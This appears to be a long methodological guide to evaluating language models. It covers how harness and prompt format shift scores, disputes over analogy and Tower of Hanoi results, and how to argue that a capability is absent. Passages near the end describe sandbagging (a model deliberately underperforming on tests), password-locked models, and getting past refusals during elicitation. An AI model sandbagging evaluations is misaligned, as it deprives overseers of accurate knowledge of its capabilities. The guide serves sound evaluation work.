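| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different effort settings. When the settings match, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. ARC Prize's testing policy is to report single runs, so we can't tell how much the scores vary by chance, and the low score at low effort is hard to interpret. But chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large at every effort level.

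More computation does not explain them either. At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter run cost about $17,300 and the Standard run about $26,100. Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

The two harnesses give the model different information when it chooses its next move, so the gap between them is not a spread across equivalent formats. Changing the separator or option labels leaves a solver with the same information. A person who forgot every thought after each move, and had only brief notes, would find the same game harder than someone with a normal memory.

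Whether the extra difficulty belongs in the test depends on what the score is used to claim. ARC Prize argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which also gives all providers the same interface. On that view, deciding what to write down is part of the ability being tested. For a customer whose software will retain the model's reasoning, that decision is an auxiliary demand, and the Provider Adapter score is more useful. The adapter still gives the model no other help. In a separate test with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

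Mixing the policies produces misleading comparisons. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra's comparable score is 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement, but part of the apparent gain came from changing the harness.

A lead under one harness may also shrink under another. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is weak evidence because it is a vendor's figure for its own product, but it is a reason not to treat Astra's 99.9% as proof of a lead over models that ARC Prize has tested only with the Standard harness.

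### Setting up the comparison

The evaluator should decide how to assign formats before seeing any scores. To compare models in ordinary use, the evaluator should give every model the same items in the same sample of formats, and report the difference between the models for each format as well as the average. To compare what the models can do, the evaluator should give each model its own format, chosen with equal effort on items outside the test, and report how many formats they tried and how much compute the search used.

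Running a shared format alongside the tuned ones takes little extra work and shows how much of a model's lead depends on tuning. If the models' ranking changes, the report should give both results. In the invented example, Y is the better choice for a company that can test its prompt and keep it fixed, while X is safer for a company whose employees each write their own prompts.

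## Find out whether a failure comes from the format or the ability

A model that does badly in every format may lack the ability, or the formats may all share a demand that it cannot meet. Averaging over more formats cannot distinguish these explanations, so the evaluator has to guess which demand is causing the failure and test that guess. Suppose a model does badly on a version of the train test that puts the departure time in a 40-row timetable. It may be unable to add 50 minutes to 14:35, or it may be reading the wrong row.

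### A sequence of checks

The table shows four checks for this example, in the order in which an evaluator would usually run them.

| Check | In the timetable example | What a high score suggests | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension check | Ask only when a named train leaves | The model can read the timetable when it has nothing else to do | The main score is weak evidence about arithmetic |
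| Matched task without the suspected demand | Show only the row that the model needs | Something about the long timetable caused the failure | The cause is the arithmetic or another demand that both versions share |
| Aid for that demand alone | Show all 40 rows but mark the right one | Finding the row was the obstacle | If the model succeeded with one row, the obstacle may be the length of the prompt |
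| Human baseline in the same notation | Give people the same timetable and instructions | The task is clear and solvable | The layout, the instructions or the answer key may be at fault |

The last step is to analyze the wrong answers. If they are exactly 50 minutes after another train's departure, the model probably read the wrong row. An answer of 14:85 means it found the right row but did not carry the extra minutes into the next hour.

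An aid can raise scores for reasons unrelated to the suspected demand, such as giving the model more tokens to work with. To check for this, the evaluator can add the same aid to the version without the demand. Suppose that marking the row raises accuracy from 40% to 80% with the full timetable, and from 90% to 92% with a single row:

```
effect specific to the demand = (80 − 40) − (92 − 90) = 38 points
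```

A model at 90% has little room to improve, so the calculation is worth repeating in log-odds. The two gains become 1.8 and 0.2, and the conclusion stays the same.

A high human score does not show that the new format is equally easy for a model.

### How a matched comparison can mislead

Hu and Frank tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on more and less demanding versions of the same problems. In one problem, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer, while the other version only checked whether it gave "$1.50" a higher probability than "$3".

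Hu and Frank then tested whether the gap between the two methods shrank as models grew. The gap shrank significantly in three of their four domains, but not for problems like the one about the coat. For Pythia, an older family of models trained on much less text, the gap hardly changed with size in most domains. They also tested ten saved versions of OLMo 7B from different points in its training, and the less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

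Guessing complicates the comparison between written and chosen answers. A model that knows nothing will pick the right one of two answers half the time but will almost never write it. Models therefore score higher when choosing even if they have no hidden ability, and the difference is largest for the weakest models.

This problem does not affect the grammar or word prediction tests. Both methods of testing grammar involved a choice between two sentences, and Hu and Frank measured the probability of the same word in both word prediction conditions. The interaction with model size was clear for word prediction (p = 0.005) but only just significant for grammar (p = 0.046). An evaluator who replaces open questions with multiple choice to remove a task demand should likewise account for the higher score expected from guessing before concluding that the model already had the ability.

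### Letter puzzles in a shuffled alphabet

Two disputes show what happens when researchers run only some of these checks. One began in 2023, when the psychologists Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or exceeded university students on several kinds of analogy problem. One kind was the letter puzzle from the first section, in which the solver sees "a b c d" become "a b c e" and has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". The puzzles used six kinds of change, including replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, removing a repeated letter and sorting letters into order.

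Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in training. They shuffled the alphabet, gave the new order in the prompt, and increased the step between letters from one to two. The example shows both steps:

```
Letters 1 to 10:   x y l k w b f z t n
Letters 11 to 18:  j r q a h v g m
Letters 19 to 26:  u o p d i c s e

Step of one:  b f z t  becomes  b f z n,  so  p d i c  becomes  p d i s
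Step of two:  q a h v  becomes  q a h m,  so  k w b f  becomes  k w b t
```

With both modifications, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of puzzle, while 121 students did about as well as they did with the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which only require deleting or rearranging letters already in the puzzle. It failed mostly on puzzles where it had to find a new letter in the shuffled order.

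Hodel and West's comprehension check was too weak to show why GPT-3 did poorly. They gave it the same puzzles with the shuffled alphabet and a step of one, and judged that it could process the new alphabet if it kept at least 30% of its original accuracy. A model could therefore lose more than half its accuracy and still pass, yet GPT-3 failed the check on the predecessor puzzles. The check also used the analogy itself instead of a simpler question, so a low score could come from the alphabet or from the reasoning.

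Lewis and Mitchell (2024) used a better check in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and GPT-3 only for the letter after. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. In cases that involved moved letters, it named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-3.5. They also made alphabets from ten non-letter symbols, and GPT-4 answered every question about these correctly.

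They then gave the puzzles to the models and to 263 people recruited online. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets. A complication is a further difference between the two halves of the puzzle, such as a longer string or a reversed order. The averages for two and three complications leave out the symbol alphabets, as does GPT-3's average for one complication.

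| | No complication | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the puzzles without complications, people did about equally well with every alphabet. The models did worse with the new alphabets, and worst with the symbols. The harder puzzles are less informative about the effect of the alphabet because people often failed them too.

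The simple symbol puzzles are the most useful for diagnosis. They only required replacing the last symbol with the next one or the first with the previous one. GPT-4 had found every next and previous symbol when asked directly, so it did not fail these puzzles because it lacked that ability. But Lewis and Mitchell cut off each reply at the closing bracket, so the model had to recognise the pattern, look up the symbol and write the answer without writing out any working. It may have failed because it had to combine these steps.

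Lewis and Mitchell's human baseline was reasonably fair. People saw a solved example first and the models did not, but the models did no better with a similar example in the prompt.

### What the code added

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the shuffled alphabet had added an auxiliary demand, counting the positions of letters. They tested GPT-4 on Hodel and West's alphabet with and without the ability to write and run code. GPT-4 did much worse than people without code, but its accuracy was not significantly different from theirs when it could use code.

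Counting was a plausible demand to test, but several conditions changed along with the code.

| | Without code | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 600 | 120 |
| Instruction | Give only the answer | No restriction |
| Usual reply | A short answer | Reasoning, often with code |
| Temperature | 0 | 1 |
| Grading | Fixed answer format | Researchers read each reply |
| Refusals | No special treatment described | Researchers asked again until the model answered |

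The improvement may therefore come from the code, from the freedom to reason in writing, or from both. To tell which, Webb and colleagues would have needed a condition in which GPT-4 was free to reason in writing but could not run code.

Their results hint that reasoning alone was not enough. In ten of the puzzles, GPT-4 had to extend a sequence with a step of two. It was free to reason in all ten, but it solved only the one where it used code to measure the step. This supports the counting explanation, though GPT-4 chose when to run code, and ten puzzles is a very small sample.

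The code also did more than count: in the worked example that Webb and colleagues print, it converted "q a h v" and "q a h m" into the positions 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17, counting from 0, then added 2 to the last position of the new string and assembled the answer. Converting the letters to numbers produced a familiar number pattern, which removed most of the unfamiliarity that Hodel and West had introduced. A numbered alphabet in the prompt would have been a narrower aid, because the model would still have had to find the pattern and apply it.

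Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They argue that a solver can see which letter follows another without knowing that "b" is the sixth letter. This is true for a step of one, because the answer is the neighbouring letter in the list. A step of two requires a very short count, and GPT-4 without code did significantly worse on those puzzles, but so did people. Lewis and Mitchell also point out that Webb and colleagues never tried the code on symbol alphabets.

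The term "human level" also leaves out large differences between kinds of puzzle. GPT-4 with code solved 70 of the 120 puzzles (58%) overall, and the table gives the results for the 20 puzzles of each kind.

| Kind of change | Solved with code, out of 20 | Errors that fit another valid rule |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 19 | 0 of 1 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 18 | 1 of 2 |
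| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Extend the sequence | 11 | 0 of 9 |
| Sort the letters | 6 | 6 of 14 |
| Replace a letter that is out of order | 0 | 16 of 20 |

The last column comes from an error analysis. In one sorting puzzle, "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w", and the solver has to apply the same change to "h r q a j". The expected answer puts the letters in alphabetical order, "j r q a h". But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives "h a q r j". A solver who gives this answer has found a relation and transferred it to new letters, so the error is poor evidence against analogical reasoning. Counting such answers as correct would raise GPT-4's score to 78%, though a fair comparison would have to regrade the human answers in the same way.

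Without code, GPT-4 made fewer errors of this type. Lewis and Mitchell classified samples of wrong answers and found a valid alternative rule behind 39% of the human errors, 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Both models sometimes followed the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the prompt, which people rarely did. Lewis and Mitchell could identify no rule behind 45% of GPT-4's errors.

Webb and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4 had been trained on the puzzles, since Hodel and West's commentary appeared before its training cutoff. GPT-4's results with code were almost the same with a newly shuffled alphabet, and an older version did about as badly without code as the newer one. Memorised answers therefore probably don't explain the improvement.

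Other puzzles in Lewis and Mitchell's study suggest that counting doesn't explain every failure. In a digit matrix, the solver completes a three-by-three grid. Replacing the digits with symbols lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 81.0% to 79.2%, but those puzzles left out patterns that depend on the order of the digits. Moving the blank away from the bottom right corner reduced GPT-4's accuracy to 47.7%, while people's accuracy rose slightly. GPT-4 had correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a test grid.

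The position of the blank may explain the failure here, since this task has no shuffled alphabet to count through. The answer is the natural continuation of the text only when the blank is in the last cell. The prompt also allowed only the answer, so the model could not first rewrite the grid with the blank at the end.

Lewis and Mitchell deliberately used simple prompts and left reasoning models for later work, so their results concern models that had to answer at once. A reasoning model would be a good test of the counting explanation because it can write out the alphabet and step through it without running code.

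### Writing out the Tower of Hanoi

The other dispute is about a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The solver has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on this and three other puzzles. They asked for the complete list of moves, each written as a disk, a starting peg and a destination. They ran 25 samples per model at each size and accepted any valid solution, even one longer than necessary. The models began to fail at about seven or eight disks, and accuracy then fell to almost zero. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked reasoning abilities that generalise beyond a certain complexity.

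Lawsen (2025) blamed the answer format in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that Claude Opus largely wrote. A move takes about 10 tokens to write, and most of the tested models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. The table shows how quickly the list of moves grows. Its last column assumes that a model gets 99.9% of moves right and that one wrong move makes the solution wrong.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
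|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0 |

The token limit makes 15 disks impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed all results for more than 12. But the limit cannot explain failures at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that accuracy fell well before the limit and suggests instead that the models cut their lists short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would end the list there to keep it from getting too long.

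The position of the first error is evidence against early stopping as the main cause. A model that stops early leaves a short list of correct moves, but Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. However, they analysed only replies in the requested format, which may have excluded some in which a model described the pattern instead of listing the moves.

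Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew. The last column of the table raises the possibility that its error rate stayed constant, which can look like a sudden loss of ability as the list grows, because a single mistake spoils the whole answer. But the model solved the puzzle almost perfectly with five disks, so its error rate there must have been roughly 0.1% per move or less. At that rate it would still have solved most puzzles with eight disks, yet the solutions it tried in its reasoning were almost never correct at that size.

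Shojaee and colleagues ran two more checks after the criticism. They set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to 0 to see whether random sampling caused the errors, and the model failed slightly earlier on the Tower of Hanoi, at eight disks instead of nine. In an earlier experiment, including the solution method in the prompt had not helped with that puzzle, perhaps because the models had already learned it. They repeated the experiment with a less familiar puzzle about jumping checkers, and the method did not help there either.

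Another of Lawsen's criticisms was clearly right. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues scored models as failing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. No prompt or aid can help a model solve these, so an evaluator should confirm that each item has a solution before running the other checks.

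### Why a program is a different task

Lawsen tried to remove the need to write a long list by asking for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 reportedly did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores or number of trials in the comment, and acknowledges in a footnote that there were too few trials for a reliable estimate.

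Even a perfect score would not show that the models could solve the original task. The standard program is very short:

```
solve(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        solve(n − 1, start, goal, spare)
        move disk n from start to goal
        solve(n − 1, spare, start, goal)
```

To move n disks, the program moves the smaller n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top. Programming textbooks often use this example, so a model may simply remember it. The program is also the same for 3 disks and 15. The computer that runs it tracks the disks and produces all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, while a model writing the list has to do this itself.

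Asking for the program therefore removes the step-by-step execution as well as the typing, and Shojaee and colleagues regard that execution as part of the reasoning they wanted to test. They compare a model using tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration by hand. This is a fair reason to exclude code, but it also narrows their claim. A person who can explain the method and write the program, but loses track after 40 moves on paper, struggles with careful execution, not with understanding the puzzle.

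The models could write the program, and being told the method did not help them list the moves. Both results suggest that the difficulty lay in carrying out the procedure. An evaluator could test whether a model can also work out a method by asking for a program that solves an unfamiliar version of the puzzle, such as one that also restricts which pegs a disk may move between.

### Shorter answers and a visible state

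Two follow-up studies still asked for the moves but removed other demands. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. They ran ten trials for each size from three to ten disks, and the model still began to fail at about eight. Since each answer was short, neither the token limit nor a tendency to avoid long lists can explain the failures.

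However, the change may have added a demand, because each request was separate and the model had to work out from the position alone where it was in the solution. A model writing one long list can see its earlier moves and continue the pattern. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also compared their results with other models' curves, which they had estimated from Shojaee and colleagues' charts. They did not report Gemini's accuracy with a single complete list, so their experiment cannot show whether shorter requests helped or hurt.

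In a second version, two copies of the model took turns and shared a memory of the moves. They did worse and began to struggle at four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so following the rules was not their main difficulty.

The same study retested River Crossing with only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. So a long list of moves is not enough to make a model fail if the moves follow a simple pattern.

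In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks for Deterministic Games*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed the need to keep track of the disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 made one move at a time through a software tool that blocked illegal moves. After every move, they could see the new position and all their earlier moves.

Both models failed at smaller sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often returned to an earlier position and then repeated the moves they had made from it. Su, Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that the models follow fixed patterns instead of reasoning. Their evidence for such a broad conclusion is weak, because they ran each test only once and used the models without their reasoning modes in the interactive condition. The full list may also have been easier because, as Su, Marques and colleagues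 mention, a model can reproduce a solution it remembers from training, which is harder to do one move at a time.

Still, showing the position did not rescue these two models. In their case, losing track of the disks cannot have been the only obstacle.

### The controls that were missing

In the letter puzzles, GPT-4 often failed in a new alphabet when it had to answer at once, even though it could name neighbouring letters. It did far better with code and free reasoning together. The experiments did not establish that difficulty with counting caused the failures, and they lacked a control that allowed free reasoning but no code on the same puzzles. If GPT-4 had reached human level in that control, the ban on reasoning before answering would have been the main obstacle. If it had stayed near its original score, the code must have supplied something essential, and a test with a numbered alphabet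 could have shown whether that was counting.

The follow-ups ruled out the token limit as the explanation for the Tower of Hanoi failures at around eight disks. The program test showed at most that the models knew the standard method. No experiment tested the same reasoning model both on writing the full list of moves and on choosing one move at a time with the position and history visible. None compared the models with people writing out the 255 moves for eight disks by hand.

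A further test could pick random positions from a correct solution and ask for the next move from each in a fresh prompt. If a model chose well from nearly all of them but still failed to complete the list, the problem would be keeping its place over many steps. If it often chose badly even when shown a single position, the length of the answer would not explain the failure.

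## Decide when a low score shows that a capability is absent

If a model reliably succeeds in one reasonable format, that shows it has the capability. Showing that a capability is absent is harder, because the model would have to fail in every reasonable format, and nobody can try them all.

The asymmetry holds only when a correct answer comes from the capability itself, rather than from a guess, a memorised solution or a hint in the prompt. An evaluator who suspects one of these still needs evidence before discarding the result. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, recommends this for suspected memorisation. Long verbatim quotes from existing solutions are one sign of it.

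### How much repeated failure shows

Failures do count against a capability. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is:

```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)     (about 3/n when n is large)
```

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

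The same calculation applies to formats. If an evaluator draws 20 formats at random from a population of reasonable ones and the model fails with all of them, up to 14% of that population may still work. People who want an answer also don't choose formats at random, but read the replies and fix what went wrong. Failures with 20 different separators are therefore weak evidence about what a skilled prompt writer could achieve.

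The more likely a test is to reveal a capability, the more a failure should lower confidence that the capability is present. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the capability is present. A failure lowers that probability to 33% if the test would reveal a real capability half the time, and to 9% if it would reveal one 90% of the time.

Evaluators can check whether a procedure would detect a capability by running it on a model known to have that capability. METR suggests using a reference model with familiar capabilities, or a "password-locked" model, which developers have trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. If the procedure misses a capability that the model certainly has, low scores on other models are weak evidence that they lack it. A capability hidden by password-locking may be easier or harder to bring out than a natural one,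 so the check gives only a rough estimate of how well the procedure works.

Easy items also help explain a low score. METR expects success rates to fall from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest, so a low rate even on easy tasks suggests a problem with the elicitation. In the train example, a model that can add 50 minutes to 14:05 but fails on journeys past midnight in the same format has probably reached the limit of its ability. A model that fails on every journey may be unable to use the format.

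### Putting bounds on the claim

When a model fails a test, a sceptic can object that it might have passed with a prompt nobody has tried. If we always accepted this objection, no test could show that a model lacks a capability.

The usual reply is to replace the untestable claim "this model cannot do X" with a narrower one, such as "people with these skills, these tools and a month of work cannot get this model to do X". A second team with the same resources can try to refute the narrower claim. METR takes this approach, aiming to measure what a model could do with "plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", meaning better prompts, tools or moderate further training.

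What counts as plausible depends on who might use the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) distinguishes malicious users by their technical skill, subject expertise and access to computing power. The table shows how the test might change with the user.

| User whom the claim covers | What the test has to include |
|---|---|
| A member of the public using a chat product | Ordinary prompts, with the product's tools and safeguards |
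| A skilled group with paid access | Many formats and attempts, its own software around the model, and efforts to get past refusals |
| Anyone who has the model's parameters | All of the above, plus fine-tuning |

The last row applies to models that developers release openly and to models that someone might steal. This case is the hardest to test because the developer can't withdraw the model if a better method appears.

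A bounded claim is only as reliable as the forecast of what users will do, and it can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A new tool or a larger reasoning budget is therefore a reason to repeat the test.

### When the capability would be dangerous

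Evaluators need stronger evidence that a capability is absent when a developer will rely on that finding to release a model. If they underestimate a model's ability to read train timetables, the developer may lose some customers. But if they miss its ability to help someone attack a power grid, the developer may release the model because the test found nothing.

The developer also gains from a low score and usually controls how hard the evaluators search. METR therefore advises that excluding or repeating runs should never reduce the total score. If doing so makes the score much lower, METR treats this as evidence of gaming.

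Rare successes also matter more in tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would score close to zero on an ordinary benchmark, but a person who can recognise a correct result and make 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting at least one. These tests should therefore report success over a stated number of attempts as well as average accuracy.

A refusal also does not show that a model lacks a capability. Someone may get past the refusal with another prompt or remove it with fine-tuning, so evaluators often test a *helpful-only* version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse. A model may also engage in *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Trying more layouts may not help with sandbagging, because the low score comes from how the model responds to being tested, not from a failure to understand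 the prompt.

### Searching for the capability

Elicitation starts with dividing up the items. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends three sets in its guide *Best Practice* (2026). An exploratory set of perhaps two to five items is for trying things out, a tuning set with 70–80% of the items is for comparing prompts and settings, and an evaluation set with the remaining 20–30% is for the final score. The sets must not overlap.

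The Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for claims that a capability is absent. A benchmark with 200 items would leave 40 to 60 for the final test. Even if the model failed all of them, its true success rate could still be 5 to 7%. An evaluator who expects a score near zero should reserve more items for the final test.

The search can then go from cheap changes to expensive ones:

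1. Check on the exploratory items that the model works properly. The Network warns that a wrong chat template or a compressed copy of the model can lower scores, and suggests comparing results with published ones.
2. Try several formats, with and without solved examples, and make sure that the scoring program can read the replies.
3. Allow more reasoning, through the prompt, the reasoning setting and a higher token limit.
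4. Add tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, and software that lets the model work in several steps.
5. Make several attempts per item and select the best, or let copies of the model criticise one another's answers.
6. Fine-tune the model on similar tasks.

The best format may change from one stage to the next. A layout that helps a model answer immediately may hinder it when it can write code, so it makes sense to retry a few formats after each major change.

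After each round, the evaluator reads the failed runs and decides what to fix. METR sorts failures into three groups.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Software cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses or breaks a simple format | Fix it and rerun, repair it and continue, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try to fix it during tuning, then let remaining failures stand |
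| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it during tuning and let the rest stand |

Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate what the model does. That is acceptable when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but would be misleading when comparing products.

The line between spurious and real failures is less clear than the table suggests. METR defines a real failure as one without an obvious fix, so the classification depends on which fixes the evaluators can think of. Before anyone told GPT-4o to repeat the whole game record, its bad chess moves would have looked like a real failure. METR says it has not confirmed by experiment that the groups behave as it expects.

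### Knowing when to stop

A stopping rule prevents evaluators from giving up as soon as the score is conveniently low. Under METR's rule, they must continue until they have fixed every spurious failure found in tuning. They must also address all the major kinds of failure, or the five most important ones if new kinds keep appearing.

A numerical rule is easier for outsiders to check. For example, the evaluators could stop when three rounds in a row, each with a different technique, together add less than 2 points on held-out items. These items should be separate from those used to write the prompts and from the final evaluation set, because repeatedly checking against the same items also tunes the prompts to them. There must also be enough items to detect a gain of that size. With 100 items and a score near 10%, the standard error is 3 points, so a 2-point gain would be hard to distinguish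 from chance.

A score may stop rising simply because the team has run out of ideas. METR suggests asking another team to try to improve the result significantly. If the second team succeeds quickly, the first one stopped too early.

### Fine-tuned chess in two formats

Many evaluators have hoped that fine-tuning would make it unnecessary to search for formats. The argument is that a capable model already has nearly everything it needs for a task, and fine-tuning only has to connect the prompt to it. This should take little training, so formats that a person can easily translate into one another should lead to about the same final performance. Fine-tuning with one sensible format would then give an approximate upper bound on performance with any of them.

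A small research project in the winter of 2023–24 tested this argument with gpt-3.5-turbo and chess. Some prompts gave the model the game so far as a single block of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nc3". Others gave the same moves in the same order as separate chat messages, alternating between the user and the assistant. The researchers stopped real games at random points from the third turn onwards and asked the model for the next move. They counted illegal moves and used the chess program Stockfish 16 to measure how much each move worsened the player's position.

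Among prompts that nearly always produced a move in the right notation, the share of illegal moves before fine-tuning ranged from about 5% with the best prompt to just over 25% with the worst. Small changes to the instructions had large effects. For example, repeating the task after the game record helped, while giving examples of correctly written moves hurt.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model separately on each prompt. This largely removed the differences between instructions within the single-block group, but the two groups still differed. The models trained on separate messages made clearly more illegal moves. They also chose the same moves as the fine-tuned single-block models less often than the single-block prompts had before fine-tuning.

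The gap in move quality was smaller. No fine-tuned chat model matched the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made illegal moves about 0.1% of the time as White and 0.25% as Black. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the chat format, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct is a different model and its prompt also had a header that presented the game as a world championship match.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can perform better in one format than it does after fine-tuning in another. An evaluator who used only separate messages and stopped when the score levelled off would have underestimated how reliably the model could follow the rules.

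It does not show that fine-tuning in general fails to reveal abilities. Other researchers objected that more training data might have closed the gap, and that OpenAI's fine-tuning service probably adjusted only a small set of added parameters. Chess may also be unusual, because the model had probably seen huge numbers of games in exactly the single-block notation. The model is also long out of date. It is sensible to fine-tune with several formats, including the one most common in training data, and to treat the best result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

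### What official guidance asks for

The guidance with the most legal weight is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement set to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

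The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and preliminary, and the comment period ran until 31 March. The International Network's guide builds on NIST AI 800-2 and still linked to the draft in July 2026.

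| Guidance | Status | Main points on elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Voluntary way to comply with binding law | Use state-of-the-art methods; match the skills of likely misusers and the expected use of the model |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft of January 2026 | Covers choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests; calls elicitation "performance optimisation" |
| International Network | Best-practice guide, July 2026 | Separate the items into three sets; record every change, the reason and the effect |
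| AI Security Institute | Protocol for its own teams, July 2025 | Set a baseline, run a pilot, fix glaring failures and report unsuccessful techniques too |
| METR | Suggested guidelines, March 2024 | Sort failures by how easily they can be fixed; follow a stopping rule; have evaluators vouch for the result |

The EU code is the most specific about resources. It calls for enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The code gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most risks and methods. But the "state of the art" standard doesn't specify a procedure, so two teams could both meet it in good faith and still search very differently.

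The International Network gives a clearer procedure, but its guide does not cover interpreting results or testing AI agents. The guide can help an evaluator run a fair test, but not decide whether a low score means that the capability is absent. METR addresses that question by asking evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is large enough to cover what further elicitation might achieve. However, METR calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published them.

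The documents complement each other fairly well. An evaluator can use the EU code to decide whose skills to match, the International Network's guide to divide the items and keep records, and METR's guidelines to handle failures and decide when to stop.

### What developers have reported

Developers' reports vary much more than the guidance. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared what eight developers disclosed about models released in 2025. It found no mention of elicitation for Meta's Llama 4, xAI's Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. These developers may have done some elicitation without reporting it, but readers have no basis for treating a low score from them as evidence that a capability is absent.

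Anthropic gave the most detail about prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it reported revising prompts after studying failures in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also reported using tools, extended reasoning and helpful-only versions of the model. OpenAI reported using custom training, software around the model and prompting for GPT-5, but did not specify in its system card which techniques it used in which tests. Google DeepMind reported using tools and repeated attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

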